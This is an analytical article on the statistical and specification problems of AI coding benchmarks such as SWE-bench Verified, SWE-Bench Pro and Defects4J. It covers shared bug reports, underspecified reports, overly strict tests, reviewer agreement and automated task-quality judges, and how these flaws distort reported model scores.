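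This suggests that siblings could leak, because a search for similar reports will find an identical one, and that example comes with a test for a closely related bug. But siblings can't explain most of StarCoder's improvement. Only 66 of the 812 bugs are in report groups, so going from failing all 66 to solving all of them would have raised StarCoder's score by 8.1 points, while the actual rise was 42.8.

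Something else must account for the rest. Examples from the same project show the model how that project writes its tests and which classes it needs. The answer may also leak more directly. Qureshi and Jiang call the retrieved examples "near-identical", and their description of the search doesn't mention excluding the bug under test. If the search included that bug, the original report would closely match its own reworded copy, and its example would contain the answer. To isolate the effect of siblings, someone would have to repeat the experiment with the tested bug excluded and compare the results with and without its siblings in the pool.

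*SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the reuse of earlier work more deliberately. The researchers took 1,100 tasks from three SWE-bench datasets and followed references between issues and pull requests to find 376 related tasks. They had an AI agent, a model that can search and edit code by itself, attempt the original tasks, then tested whether records of these attempts helped agents with the related tasks.

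On a subset of 99 related tasks, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 26.26% without help and 34.34% when given a short summary of the right earlier attempt. When the agent had to choose from all the summaries itself, it found the right one for only about a third of the tasks and solved 22.22%, fewer than without help. The full record of the right attempt, over 100 times as long as a summary, raised the rate by only one point.

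These percentages come from small numbers. The best result is 34 tasks against 26, and if the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points. The results on all 376 tasks are more convincing. The right summary helped all five agents tested, by 1.1 to 5.3 points. The researchers didn't check whether the earlier attempts had succeeded, so a summary of a correct fix might help more.

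Most of these related tasks have their own issue reports, so they aren't siblings in the sense used here. In at least 113 of the 376, however, the same pull request resolved both the related issue and the original one, so the agent received notes from an earlier attempt at the same code change. These tasks may account for much of the improvement, but Zhu and colleagues don't give separate results for them.

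In an ordinary evaluation, where the model starts each task afresh, most of this help isn't available. An agent can get it if it keeps a memory between tasks, if its examples come from the benchmark, or if its developers trained it on some tasks and tested it on others that share their reports. Even in an ordinary evaluation, when two fixes cite the same report, the starting code for the later task usually contains the earlier fix and its tests, and the model can read both.

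### What to state with a score

Miller suggests printing the number of groups next to the number of questions, and the clustered standard error in brackets after the score. For a benchmark built from issue reports, the size of the largest group and the score with each report counted once are also useful. If there are too few groups for a reliable clustered error, the evaluator can calculate the error at ρ = 1 and report it as an upper limit. A comparison between two models also needs the standard error of the difference between their scores.

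The evaluator should also report where the prompt examples came from, whether the model had access to earlier tasks, and whether its training data included other tasks with the same report. For the Defects4J example, a short statement would be enough: "GPT-4o reproduced 36.5% of 812 bugs, described in 775 different reports. The largest group of bugs sharing a report has three. The standard error is 1.7 points, or at most 1.8 allowing for shared reports. All prompt examples were fixed in advance and came from outside the test set." The group size of three is an assumption, and the last sentence applies only if the examples were in fact chosen that way.

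## Judging whether a report contains enough to solve its task

A script can find most shared reports, but a person or a language model has to judge whether a report contains enough information. Both have done this for thousands of tasks. These judges disagree so often that a benchmark's published share of underspecified reports depends heavily on how its builders combined the verdicts.

### The test to apply

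The usual test is whether a competent developer who has the report and the code, but can't see the hidden tests, could tell what is required. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, the guide for the people who reviewed tasks for SWE-bench Verified, specifies that the developer is experienced, can read the whole codebase and can't ask anyone for clarification. Reviewers had to consider only the main text of the report, ignoring external links and the discussion below it. OpenAI later told them to assume that the developer could see any images embedded in the text.

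A report can omit many details and still be sufficient, because the code often supplies them. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper on checking benchmark tasks automatically, discusses two Django tasks whose reports omit too much. In each, the hidden test checks the exact wording of a message that the report never mentions.

In one task, a user complains that some Django commands respond to bad input with a long error trace instead of a short usage message. The test checks for a line ending in "invalid int value: 'twelve'". Python's standard argparse library generates that line, so a developer who makes the requested repair gets the right wording automatically.

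The other task, django-15869, asks developers to deprecate a template filter called length_is, which means warning users that a later version will remove it. The test checks the text of the warning, but here the developer has to write that text, and nothing in the code determines it. Two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, searched the project, found other tests that check exact deprecation warnings, and concluded that this one was fair. Those tests show that the project checks the wording of its warnings, but not what this warning should say.

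For each detail missing from a report, a reviewer can ask whether a sensible fix could get that detail wrong. Answering usually requires reading the surrounding code, so OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, gave its AI investigators access to each project.

### Three tasks with missing requirements

In scikit-learn-14520, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that one of its text-processing tools accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it. The user points to the two relevant lines of code and ends by asking, "Is there anything I am missing?" A developer could reasonably make the setting work, remove it, or explain in the documentation that it does nothing. The project's developers decided to keep ignoring it and warn users that it would be removed.

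The hidden test turns the setting on and checks for a deprecation warning whose exact text names both the version that deprecated the setting and the version that will remove it. The developers agreed on this text while discussing the pull request. Someone who guessed that the developers wanted a warning, and guessed both version numbers, would still fail if they worded it differently. OpenAI called the task nearly impossible.

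In pylint-4551, a user asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program, to show type hints. These are notes in Python code that say, for example, that a variable holds text. The hidden tests begin by importing get_annotation, a function that the developers created for their fix and that the report doesn't mention. If a solution does the same work in a function with another name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run. The SWE-bench filter for new function names missed this task.

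The third example, sympy-18199, comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), as does the pylint task. It involves nthroot_mod, a SymPy function that solves equations of the form

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

The function looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The reporter points out that when a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function leaves it out. For example, if a = 17², n = 5 and p = 17, the answer should include 0.

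That report is short, correct and easy to follow. But the pull request behind the task fixed three issues with the same function, and the task description contains only one of them. According to the pull request's summary, the function now also supports composite moduli (values of p that are not prime). The hidden tests cover all three issues, and OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

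Under the SWE-bench procedure, the description should have included all three texts, and OpenAI doesn't explain why two are missing. A script could look for similar cases by comparing the issues listed as fixed in each pull request with those in the task description.

The scikit-learn report looks doubtful on its own because it ends in a question. The SymPy report looks complete until someone compares it with the tests, and the same is largely true of the pylint report, so a reviewer who reads only the reports will probably accept the SymPy and pylint ones.

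A model's success on a task doesn't prove that the report is sufficient, because the model may remember details that the report leaves out. The tests for django-14725 require a new parameter called edit_only, which the report doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

### A fault of the report or of the test

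Adding the text of the warning to the report would make the scikit-learn task fair, and so would changing the test to accept any deprecation warning that mentions the setting. The same mismatch can therefore count as a fault of the report or of the test. OpenAI's guide for reviewers lists this task as an example of both a vague report and bad tests.

Counts of defects depend on how the defects are classified. In February 2026, OpenAI called tests "narrow" if they enforced one implementation detail, such as the function name in the pylint task, and "wide" if they checked functionality missing from the description, as in the SymPy task. Its later audit called narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts" (a prompt is the text the model receives). The same defect in the SymPy task was therefore classed first as a problem with the test and later as a problem with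 the description.

Other researchers use different criteria. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call a test overspecified if it enforces details that the task doesn't state, which covers all three examples. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, has a category for any behaviour, name or file that the tests require and the instructions omit. Because the criteria differ, two studies of the same tasks can agree about every task and still publish different numbers of underspecified reports.

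One workable way to divide the cases is by whether a user of the software would care about the missing detail. Users of nthroot_mod care whether it handles composite moduli, so the report is underspecified without that detail. Users don't care what an internal pyreverse function is named, so the test that requires a particular name is overly strict. The scikit-learn warning falls between the two, because users will read it but many wordings would serve them equally well.

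### Human review in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified came out of a human review in 2024. OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to examine 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. The developers first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. They didn't need to know the projects in advance, but had time to explore each one.

Three developers separately rated each task's report and tests from 0 to 3 and had to explain both ratings in at least 100 characters.

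| Rating | The report | The tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | All correct solutions pass |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible reading | Most correct solutions pass, but unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | It is vague, and success could mean several things | Some perfectly reasonable solutions fail |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or check something else |

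OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings for each question. It removed every task with a 2 or 3 on either question, along with tasks that had another major problem. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified report and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. Altogether, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 539. It picked 500 of these, keeping as many of the hardest as it could.

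These two figures add up to 99.4%, but OpenAI removed only 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31.1% must have had both flags. That means at least four out of five tasks with a flagged report also had flagged tests. This overlap would be expected if reviewers often recorded the same mismatch twice, though in some tasks different reviewers may have raised the two flags for unrelated reasons.

OpenAI asked reviewers to familiarise themselves with the pull request before they read the report. This may have made some reports look clearer than they were, because someone who already knows the fix can easily read it into a vague description. It would be safer to have reviewers read the report and the code, write down what they think a solution must do, and only then look at the fix and the tests.

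### The effect of keeping the worst rating

Keeping the worst of three ratings catches more flawed tasks but also discards many sound ones. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks and their mistakes are independent. A sound task is kept only if all three accept it, so the rule keeps 0.9³, or 72.9%, of sound tasks and removes 27.1%. If the 10% applies separately to the report and to the tests, a sound task has to pass six judgments, and the loss rises to 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

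Other rules strike a different balance between false flags and missed flaws. The table is based on the same assumed false-flag rate of 10% and on the assumption that each reviewer notices 60% of real flaws.

| A task is flagged if | Sound tasks flagged | Flawed tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any reviewer objects | 27.1% | 93.6% |
| at least two object | 2.8% | 64.8% |
| all three object | 0.1% | 21.6% |

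With these rates, a dataset in which only 17% of the reports were really flawed would produce a flag rate of about 38%, close to the one OpenAI published. The 10% and 60% are invented, so this isn't an estimate of the true share, but it shows that 38.3% can't be taken as the proportion of SWE-bench reports that are too vague to use. OpenAI says its filter probably removes too much, which it accepted to gain confidence in the remaining tasks. That is a sensible choice for someone selecting 500 good tasks from a large pool.

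The rule doesn't protect against a flaw that all three reviewers overlook. The pylint and SymPy tasks are both in SWE-bench Verified, so all three reviewers of each task rated its report and tests 0 or 1. If each reviewer independently missed 40% of flaws, only 6.4% of flawed tasks would pass review. The real share could be much higher, because the reviewers followed the same guide and probably missed the same things.

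### How far the reviewers agreed

OpenAI published the individual ratings, and other researchers have used them to measure how often the reviewers agreed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* kept only the tasks on which all three reviewers gave the same verdict, counting ratings of 0 and 1 as acceptable and 2 and 3 as flawed. Its counts imply that all three agreed on 1,110 of the 1,699 reports and judged only about 61 of those flawed.

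OpenAI's 38.3% is the share of reports that at least one of three reviewers considered underspecified, or about 651 reports. For about 590 of these, at least one other reviewer thought the report was good enough. If all three reviewers had to agree that a report was underspecified, the share would be 3.6%. Reviewers agreed more about the tests, which at least one reviewer flagged in about 1,038 tasks and all three flagged in about 321.

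*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement among OpenAI's reviewers with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Alpha was 0.41 for their judgments of the tests and 0.24 for their judgments of the reports (0.21 in another passage of the paper). A common rule of thumb treats labels as unreliable when alpha is below about 0.67.

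Oliva and colleagues also applied OpenAI's scale themselves, to 840 tasks from another dataset, SWE-Gym. Seven software researchers worked for seven weeks, with two people on each task and weekly meetings to settle disagreements. The work took 882 hours, a little over an hour per task. Their weekly alpha stayed between 0.24 and 0.46 for the reports and ranged from 0.39 down to slightly below zero for the tests. They agreed most in a week dominated by a project they had already discussed in depth, and least when they moved to one they didn't know well. Reviewers' knowledge of the project seems to matter a great deal, which makes sense if they have to decide what a developer could work out from the code.

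### Reports without a description in Defects4J

Qureshi and Jiang examined 812 Defects4J reports and found that 47 of them (5.8%) lacked relevant information. These reports usually came with attached files, one containing a patch that fixes the bug and another updating the tests. The missing information is understandable if the person who filed the report already had a fix and only needed a place to submit it. A benchmark can't make up for it by giving the model the attachments, because they include the fix.

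The difference between this 5.8% and OpenAI's 38.3% doesn't show that Defects4J has better reports. Qureshi and Jiang asked whether a report would let someone write a meaningful test, and they don't describe a severity scale or say how many people judged each report. They also don't mention comparing the reports with the hidden tests, so a report like the SymPy one could have passed. They didn't measure how the 47 reports affect a model's score.

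Qureshi and Jiang's data shows that a checklist of parts would be a poor substitute for judgment. Only 26% of the Defects4J reports state the expected or actual output, and 47% include test code. Requiring both would rule out most of the reports, including many that Qureshi and Jiang considered adequate.

### SPICE

Oliva and colleagues estimate that reviewing 1,000 tasks by hand costs about $100,000. Their system, SPICE, uses a language model to do it for $5.10, of which 11 cents goes to judging the reports and the rest to judging the tests.

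SPICE judges a report by giving a model the title, the description and a checklist. Oliva and colleagues based the checklist on OpenAI reviewers' explanations for 20 tasks. These explanations mention problems such as missing context and vague language. The model rates the report three times, and SPICE takes the majority rating. SPICE judges the tests using a coding assistant called Aider, which also supplies the reference patch, the tests and a summary of the project's code.

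On 110 tasks from SWE-bench, SPICE's verdicts matched the majority of OpenAI's three reviewers 87.3% of the time for reports and 68.5% for tests, using the best model for each. The figure for reports is hard to interpret because Oliva and colleagues don't say how many of the 110 reports the majority had flagged. If few were flagged, a program that approved every report would also score very well.

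In a second check, members of their team read SPICE's verdicts and explanations for 48 tasks. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts on reports and 60% of those on tests, where SPICE tended to be too strict. They saw SPICE's reasoning before giving their own opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree.

A more basic limitation of SPICE is that its model sees neither the code nor the hidden tests when it judges a report. It may therefore reject a terse report that any developer on the project would understand, because it can't check whether the code supplies the missing details. It also can't detect that the tests cover two further issues, as in the SymPy task. SPICE's separate check of the tests might detect that problem, but it is less accurate than the check of the report.

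### The SWE-rebench V2 panel

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) used three different language models to filter a large collection of tasks for training AI agents. Each model received OpenAI's question and scale, an example report for each rating, and the report itself with the reference patch and tests. A task stayed in the collection only if all three models rated the report adequate. This step, which also removed tasks that might contain sensitive information, cut the collection by 20%, from 41,349 tasks to 33,049.

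To choose this setup, the researchers compared several versions on the 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, using the worst of the three human ratings as the correct answer. They measured each version's precision (the share of its flags that were right) and recall (the share of flawed reports it flagged).

| Setup | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One model, OpenAI's instructions | 75% | 24% |
| The same, with extra advice added | 66% | 40% |
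| The same as the first row, with the patch and tests shown | 83% | 10% |
| One model, an older prompt | 76% | 22% |
| Three models, older prompt, average rating | 73% | 31% |
| Three models, older prompt, "consensus" | 88% | 6% |

Showing the model the patch and tests cut its recall by more than half, even though the tests reveal requirements that the report omits. One possible explanation is that a model that has seen the fix finds the report clearer than it is, as a person might. The researchers chose this version anyway because they cared most about precision.

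The "consensus" result doesn't fit the rule that Badertdinov and colleagues describe, in which one model's objection is enough to remove a task. Under that rule, three models should catch more flawed reports than one, but recall fell from 22% to 6%. A drop would make sense if a task were removed only when all three models objected. The tested panel would also have flagged fewer than 3% of the SWE-bench tasks, far below the 20% that the actual filter removed. The published accuracy therefore probably belongs to a different rule from the one used to build the dataset, and the tested panel also used a different prompt.

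The 6% recall is low partly because the standard of comparison counts a report as flawed if even one reviewer objected. A judge that flagged exactly the 61 reports to which all three reviewers objected would have a recall of only 9%.

### ExLabel

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (October 2026) presents ExLabel, a system that learns from past human labels. ExLabel starts with an empty store of lessons and goes through tasks that people have already judged.

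1. A language model summarises the type of task, the problem and what the tests check.
2. ExLabel searches its store for lessons from similar tasks, picks the three most useful, and has the model predict the human verdict.
3. The model compares its prediction with the real verdict and writes a new lesson about what it got right or wrong.
4. The model adds the lesson to the store, and may edit or delete older ones.

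ExLabel carries out only the first two steps for a new task. One of its lessons, from a task in the data library xarray, is that a test of an error message should accept different wordings unless the exact words matter.

To measure accuracy, the researchers built a dataset called SWE-TQ from human ratings of SWE-bench and of Multi-SWE-bench, which covers seven other programming languages. They kept only unanimous ratings and removed those they considered mistaken. The Python test set has 300 reports, of which 18 are underspecified.

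The paper mainly reports accuracy as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, but the counts here can be calculated from its tables. With three language models, ExLabel found 7, 11 and 11 of the 18 underspecified reports and wrongly flagged between 2 and 7 of the 282 sound ones. The researchers ran SPICE on the same reports with the same models. It found 14, 18 and 18 of the underspecified reports but wrongly flagged between 21 and 81 of the sound ones.

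| System | Standard of comparison | Flawed reports found | Sound reports flagged | Cost per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Unanimous reviewers | 14–18 of 18 | 21–81 of 282 | $0.50–$3.00 |
| ExLabel | Unanimous reviewers | 7–11 of 18 | 2–7 of 282 | $2.10–$6.80 |
| SWE-rebench V2 "consensus" | Worst of three ratings | about 39 of 651 | about 5 of 1,048 | Not published |

ExLabel has a higher F1 score than SPICE with every model. It is also better suited to deleting bad tasks automatically, since SPICE would delete many good ones. But SPICE might be preferable if someone has time to read the reports it flags, because it missed none of the 18 flawed reports with two of the three models. All these rates are uncertain because the sample has so few flawed reports.

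ExLabel did much worse outside Python. It found 9 of 26 underspecified reports with each of the three models and wrongly flagged between 13 and 36 of the 547 sound ones, so most of its flags were wrong.

It was better at recognising bad tests in Python, where it found between 39 and 52 of 56 and wrongly flagged between 7 and 23 of 109. Checking tests costs more, up to about $19 per 1,000 tasks. With the stored lessons, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three models, found 52 of the 56 bad tests, compared with only 4 without them. When Luna judged reports, the lessons mainly reduced its false flags, from 16 to 7, while the number of underspecified reports it found rose only from 10 to 11.

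### What agreement with human labels shows

A system that agrees with human reviewers has learned to apply their standard, which is useful to a benchmark builder who trusts that standard and can't afford the reviewers. But this agreement doesn't prove that the system is right about whether a task is fair.

The choice of human labels also affects how hard these judgments look. SPICE was scored against the majority label, the SWE-rebench V2 panel against the worst of three ratings, and ExLabel only on tasks where all the annotators agreed. Requiring agreement gives cleaner labels but leaves out about a third of the SWE-bench reports, the ones people find hard to judge, so ExLabel's accuracy on an ordinary mixture of reports is probably lower.

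The benchmark's builders also removed tasks whose tests reviewers had accepted if a test checks for an exact error message that the report doesn't give. They removed 148 such tasks from the Python data, apparently nearly all from the 660 or so whose tests all three reviewers had accepted. If the builders were right to remove these tasks, all three reviewers missed the same flaw in more than a fifth of the tasks they had unanimously accepted.

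But their main example is the Django task in which argparse generates the message. The reviewers had good reason to accept that test, because a normal fix produces the required wording. The researchers' example of a report that was misjudged, from the plotting library matplotlib, is also debatable. They argue that key information is available only through links, including one to an image, but OpenAI had told reviewers to assume that embedded images would be visible. The reviewers followed their instructions, although the report may be insufficient for models if a benchmark gives them only the text.

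The cleaning also makes ExLabel's task easier. A system that flags every test requiring an exact message that the report doesn't state will rarely lose points for it, because few such tests labeled "acceptable" remain in the dataset. On real tasks, the same system would flag tests like the argparse one.

Evidence from outside the labels is more helpful. In ExLabel, a small coding model trained on solutions to tasks that the system had accepted solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified. A copy trained on the unfiltered collection solved 54.4%, although it had more than twice as many solutions. Filtering evidently removed something harmful, but it may also have removed many good tasks, and a single overall result can't show which verdicts were right.

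Aggarwal and Hu had two language models score each task for overspecified tests, and counted a task as flawed only if both models gave it at least 3. On tasks that human audits had already examined, the models flagged 89% of those found to be flawed and 4% of those known to be fine. They then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, in which three reviewers had accepted every task. If the models' error rates are the same there, about 22% of that benchmark has overspecified tests.

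### Testing a verdict by running code

A reviewer who says a reasonable solution would fail can try to prove it by writing one. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) did this in an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym. Language models first marked details in the tests that the report might not justify. For each detail, an AI agent wrote a fix that followed the report but differed from the reference patch in that detail, then ran the hidden tests on it. The audit recorded a fault only if the fix failed the tests and the models that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the report.

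For the pylint task, the agent would make pyreverse show type hints but give the new function a different name. The resulting import error would prove that the tests depend on the name. For the Django task with the argparse message, the agent would have to find a sensible repair that changes the wording. It would probably fail, which would be evidence that the test is fair.

The repaired SWE-Bench Pro used a similar check in addition to comparing instructions, tests and reference patches. Its builders ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task and had another model examine the failures. They flagged a task when the tests rejected a patch that fitted a reasonable reading of the instructions. Because these patches came from ordinary attempts at the task, the builders didn't have to guess which alternatives a model might try.

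Running the tests shows whether they reject a particular fix, but someone still has to decide whether that fix is reasonable. This is a narrower question than whether the report is clear enough, and reviewers can answer it by examining a specific patch. The method can also miss flaws, because an agent may not produce a reasonable fix that the tests would reject.

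## Estimating how many failures come from the tasks and not the models

Once an audit has counted a benchmark's defective tasks, simple arithmetic gives an idea of what they do to a model's score. Let u be the share of tasks that are defective, s the model's solve rate on the sound tasks, and g its pass rate on the defective ones. Then

observed score = (1 − u)·s + u·g

Suppose a fifth of the tasks are defective and a model solves 90% of the sound ones. It scores 72% if it passes none of the defective tasks, 78% if it passes 30% of them, and 92% if it passes them all. In general, if u is the share of tasks that are defective, g is the model's pass rate on them, and s is its pass rate on sound tasks, the score differs from s by u(g − s). The score therefore understates the model's ability when g is below s and overstates it when g is above s. Overly strict tests and missing requirements lower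 g, while low-coverage tests and a model's memory of the original fix raise it.

Leaderboards show only the observed score. Finding u requires an audit, and finding g also requires the audit's verdict on each task, which auditors don't always release. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published the findings of its SWE-Bench Pro audit but not the labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, outsiders have to assume a value for g, and their estimate of how many failures come from the tasks depends heavily on that value.

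### A case with all three values

For SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu supply every number in the formula. Their two language models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks as having overly strict tests, so u is 23.4%. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 88% of the other tasks but only 31% of the flagged ones. The formula gives them an average score of about 74.7%, and nearly two thirds of their failures were on flagged tasks.

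Models would fail some flagged tasks even with fair tests, so flaws in the tasks don't explain all of these failures. If the flagged tasks were otherwise no harder than the rest, fair tests would add u(s − g), or about 13 points, to the average score. Aggarwal and Hu measured the gain more directly. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen test requirements that the report didn't support, then retested 2,186 patches that had failed those tests but broken nothing else. Of these, 1,331 now passed. If all of them were correct, the median submission would gain 45 tasks, or 9 points.

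The flagged tasks are probably harder than average even without counting the effect of their tests. The 9 points are an upper limit because a loosened test may accept a wrong patch. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the newly passing patches they inspected missed a case related to the one in the issue report. On this evidence, overly strict tests explain at most about a third of the failures of strong systems on SWE-bench Verified.

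### GPT-4o's two scores in 2024

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it compared GPT-4o's scores on SWE-bench and Verified using several open-source scaffolds (the software through which a model reads and edits code). The best result came with Agentless, where GPT-4o scored 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified.

Reviewers rejected 68.3% of the tasks they examined. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the accepted tasks and 16% of all tasks, it must have solved about 8% of the rejected ones. The rejected tasks include both defective and sound ones, because one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task.

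Verified is somewhat easier than SWE-bench by the reviewers' estimates, but not by enough to double a score. The reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish 91% of the tasks in Verified within an hour, compared with 77.8% of the original tasks. Even if GPT-4o solved none of the longer tasks, it would have solved 20.6% of the shorter ones in SWE-bench, and raising their share to 91% would have lifted its total only to 18.7%. A larger share of very quick fixes could add a little more.

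OpenAI also compared scores within each difficulty level, averaging over all the scaffolds it tested. Scores on Verified rose within levels, most clearly in the two easiest, which have the most tasks. A larger share of easy tasks would not explain this, because it would leave scores within each level unchanged. That is roughly what happened with SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset deliberately made easier. Flaws in the rejected tasks should not have affected their difficulty levels, because reviewers estimated the time for each task on the assumption that nothing was wrong with it.

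The time estimates are rough, though. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) mentions a small trial in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four fixes that reviewers had estimated would take under 15 minutes. Vague reports may also come from messier problems, so rejected tasks could be harder than accepted ones with the same time estimate. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once. Even so, defective tasks probably caused most of the rise in solve rates, because the rise is large and appears even among tasks with the same time estimate, where a change in the mix of easy and hard tasks would not produce it.

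### The tasks that o3 failed

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February, OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset. It ran o3, one of its reasoning models, 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

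They found serious defects in 59.4% of these tasks.

| Defect | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of functionality that the report doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 defective tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model scoring 80.9% would then have solved nearly 97% of the sound tasks, leaving little room for improvement, and about 86% of its failures would be on defective tasks.

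Brand and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, had reached a lower estimate eight months earlier. They took the five best submissions at the time, found 85 tasks that none of them had solved, and read 40 of these. They judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gives an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. When they extended the estimate to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved, it rose to 10%. They settled on a range of 5% to 10%.

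The two audits covered different sets of tasks, but this explains only part of the gap. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were defective, that would be 48 tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark, well short of 16.4%. Most of the difference must come from the verdicts. OpenAI had more reviewers for each task, while the 35% figure comes from a sample of 40 and has a wide margin of error (roughly 20% to 50%). Brand and Denain say they judged strictly to get an upper bound, which makes their lower figure more surprising. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, repeats the range of 5% to 10% but also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

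The table shows what each estimate implies for a model that scores 80.9%. Its last two columns use the 31% pass rate that Aggarwal and Hu measured on their flagged tasks.

| Source of the estimate | Defective tasks | Solve rate on sound tasks if no defective task passes | Solve rate on sound tasks if 31% pass | Share of failures on defective tasks if 31% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, low | 5% | 85.2% | 83.5% | 18% |
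| Brand and Denain, high | 10% | 89.9% | 86.4% | 36% |
| OpenAI | 16.4% | 96.8% | 90.7% | 59% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 23.4% | impossible | 96.1% | 85% |

The entry is "impossible" because a model that passed only the other 76.6% of tasks could not score 80.9%. If Aggarwal and Hu's count is right, models with that score must have passed some of the flagged tasks, and their data confirms this.

A few failures come from the setup used to run the tasks rather than from the reports or tests. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, for instance because a test needs the internet. OpenAI used 477 tasks to evaluate GPT-5. Counting Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks as failures could lower a model's score by up to 3.2 percentage points, although 11 of them have each had at least one successful run in another evaluation.

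### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It withdrew that advice in July after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best reported score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and some attempts by models to flag 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to each project's code investigated every task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference patch before seeing the filter's analysis. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), which OpenAI summarises as about 30%.

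The engineers named the same kind of fault as the agents in 74% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* misreports OpenAI's figure as agreement on whether tasks were flawed. The figure is also not adjusted for chance agreement, and the engineers could choose several categories for one task, which makes an overlap more likely. The two groups agreed more closely on whether tasks were flawed at all, since "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task.

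OpenAI's categories included overly strict tests, underspecified reports, low-coverage tests and misleading descriptions. The Decoder gives an example of a misleading description from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

The groups differed most over low-coverage tests, which accept incomplete work. The agents judged these to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Excluding these tasks, the agents found 170 faulty tasks (23.3%) and the engineers found 180 (24.6%), so the two groups nearly agreed on how many tasks reject correct work.

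Scale AI came closest to replying in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which its researchers published with colleagues from Reflection AI in October 2026. The paper cites OpenAI's estimate without disputing it, and its own review led to 480 tasks being repaired or removed. The table compares its counts with OpenAI's.

| Main fault | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's engineers | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and tests don't match | 23.3% | 24.6% | 21.3% |
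| Tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Description gives away the solution or tests | – | – | 3.0% |
| Faulty grading software or environment | – | – | 33.8% |
| Other | – | – | 2.9% |
| Total | 27.4% | 34.1% | 65.7% |

The first row combines strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions because the studies divide these differently. Its three figures are very close, even though reviewers disagree a lot about individual tasks. The total of 65.7% is not comparable with the others because most of the extra tasks needed a change only to their grading files, often to stop the grader from running a project's whole test suite. Many of these faults may never have changed a result.

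The repairs also show that some failures came from the tasks. The researchers examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions, including 18 that no system they tried had solved in the old version. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. On the 642 tasks in the new edition, the best system scores 99.4%.

### Scores above the ceiling

Low-coverage tests don't stop a model from passing, so they don't lower the maximum score. If models could pass none of the other broken tasks, the maximum for SWE-Bench Pro would be 561 of 731 tasks (76.7%) by the agents' count and 551 (75.4%) by the engineers'. The reported 80.3% amounts to 587 tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 26 of the 170 tasks that the agents judged unfair, or at least 36 of the engineers' 180.

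The true number is probably higher, because no model is likely to have solved every sound task. A model that solved 95% of the sound tasks would need to pass about 54 of the 170 unfair tasks, or 64 of the 180. That is roughly a third, close to the 31% that Aggarwal and Hu found on SWE-bench Verified.

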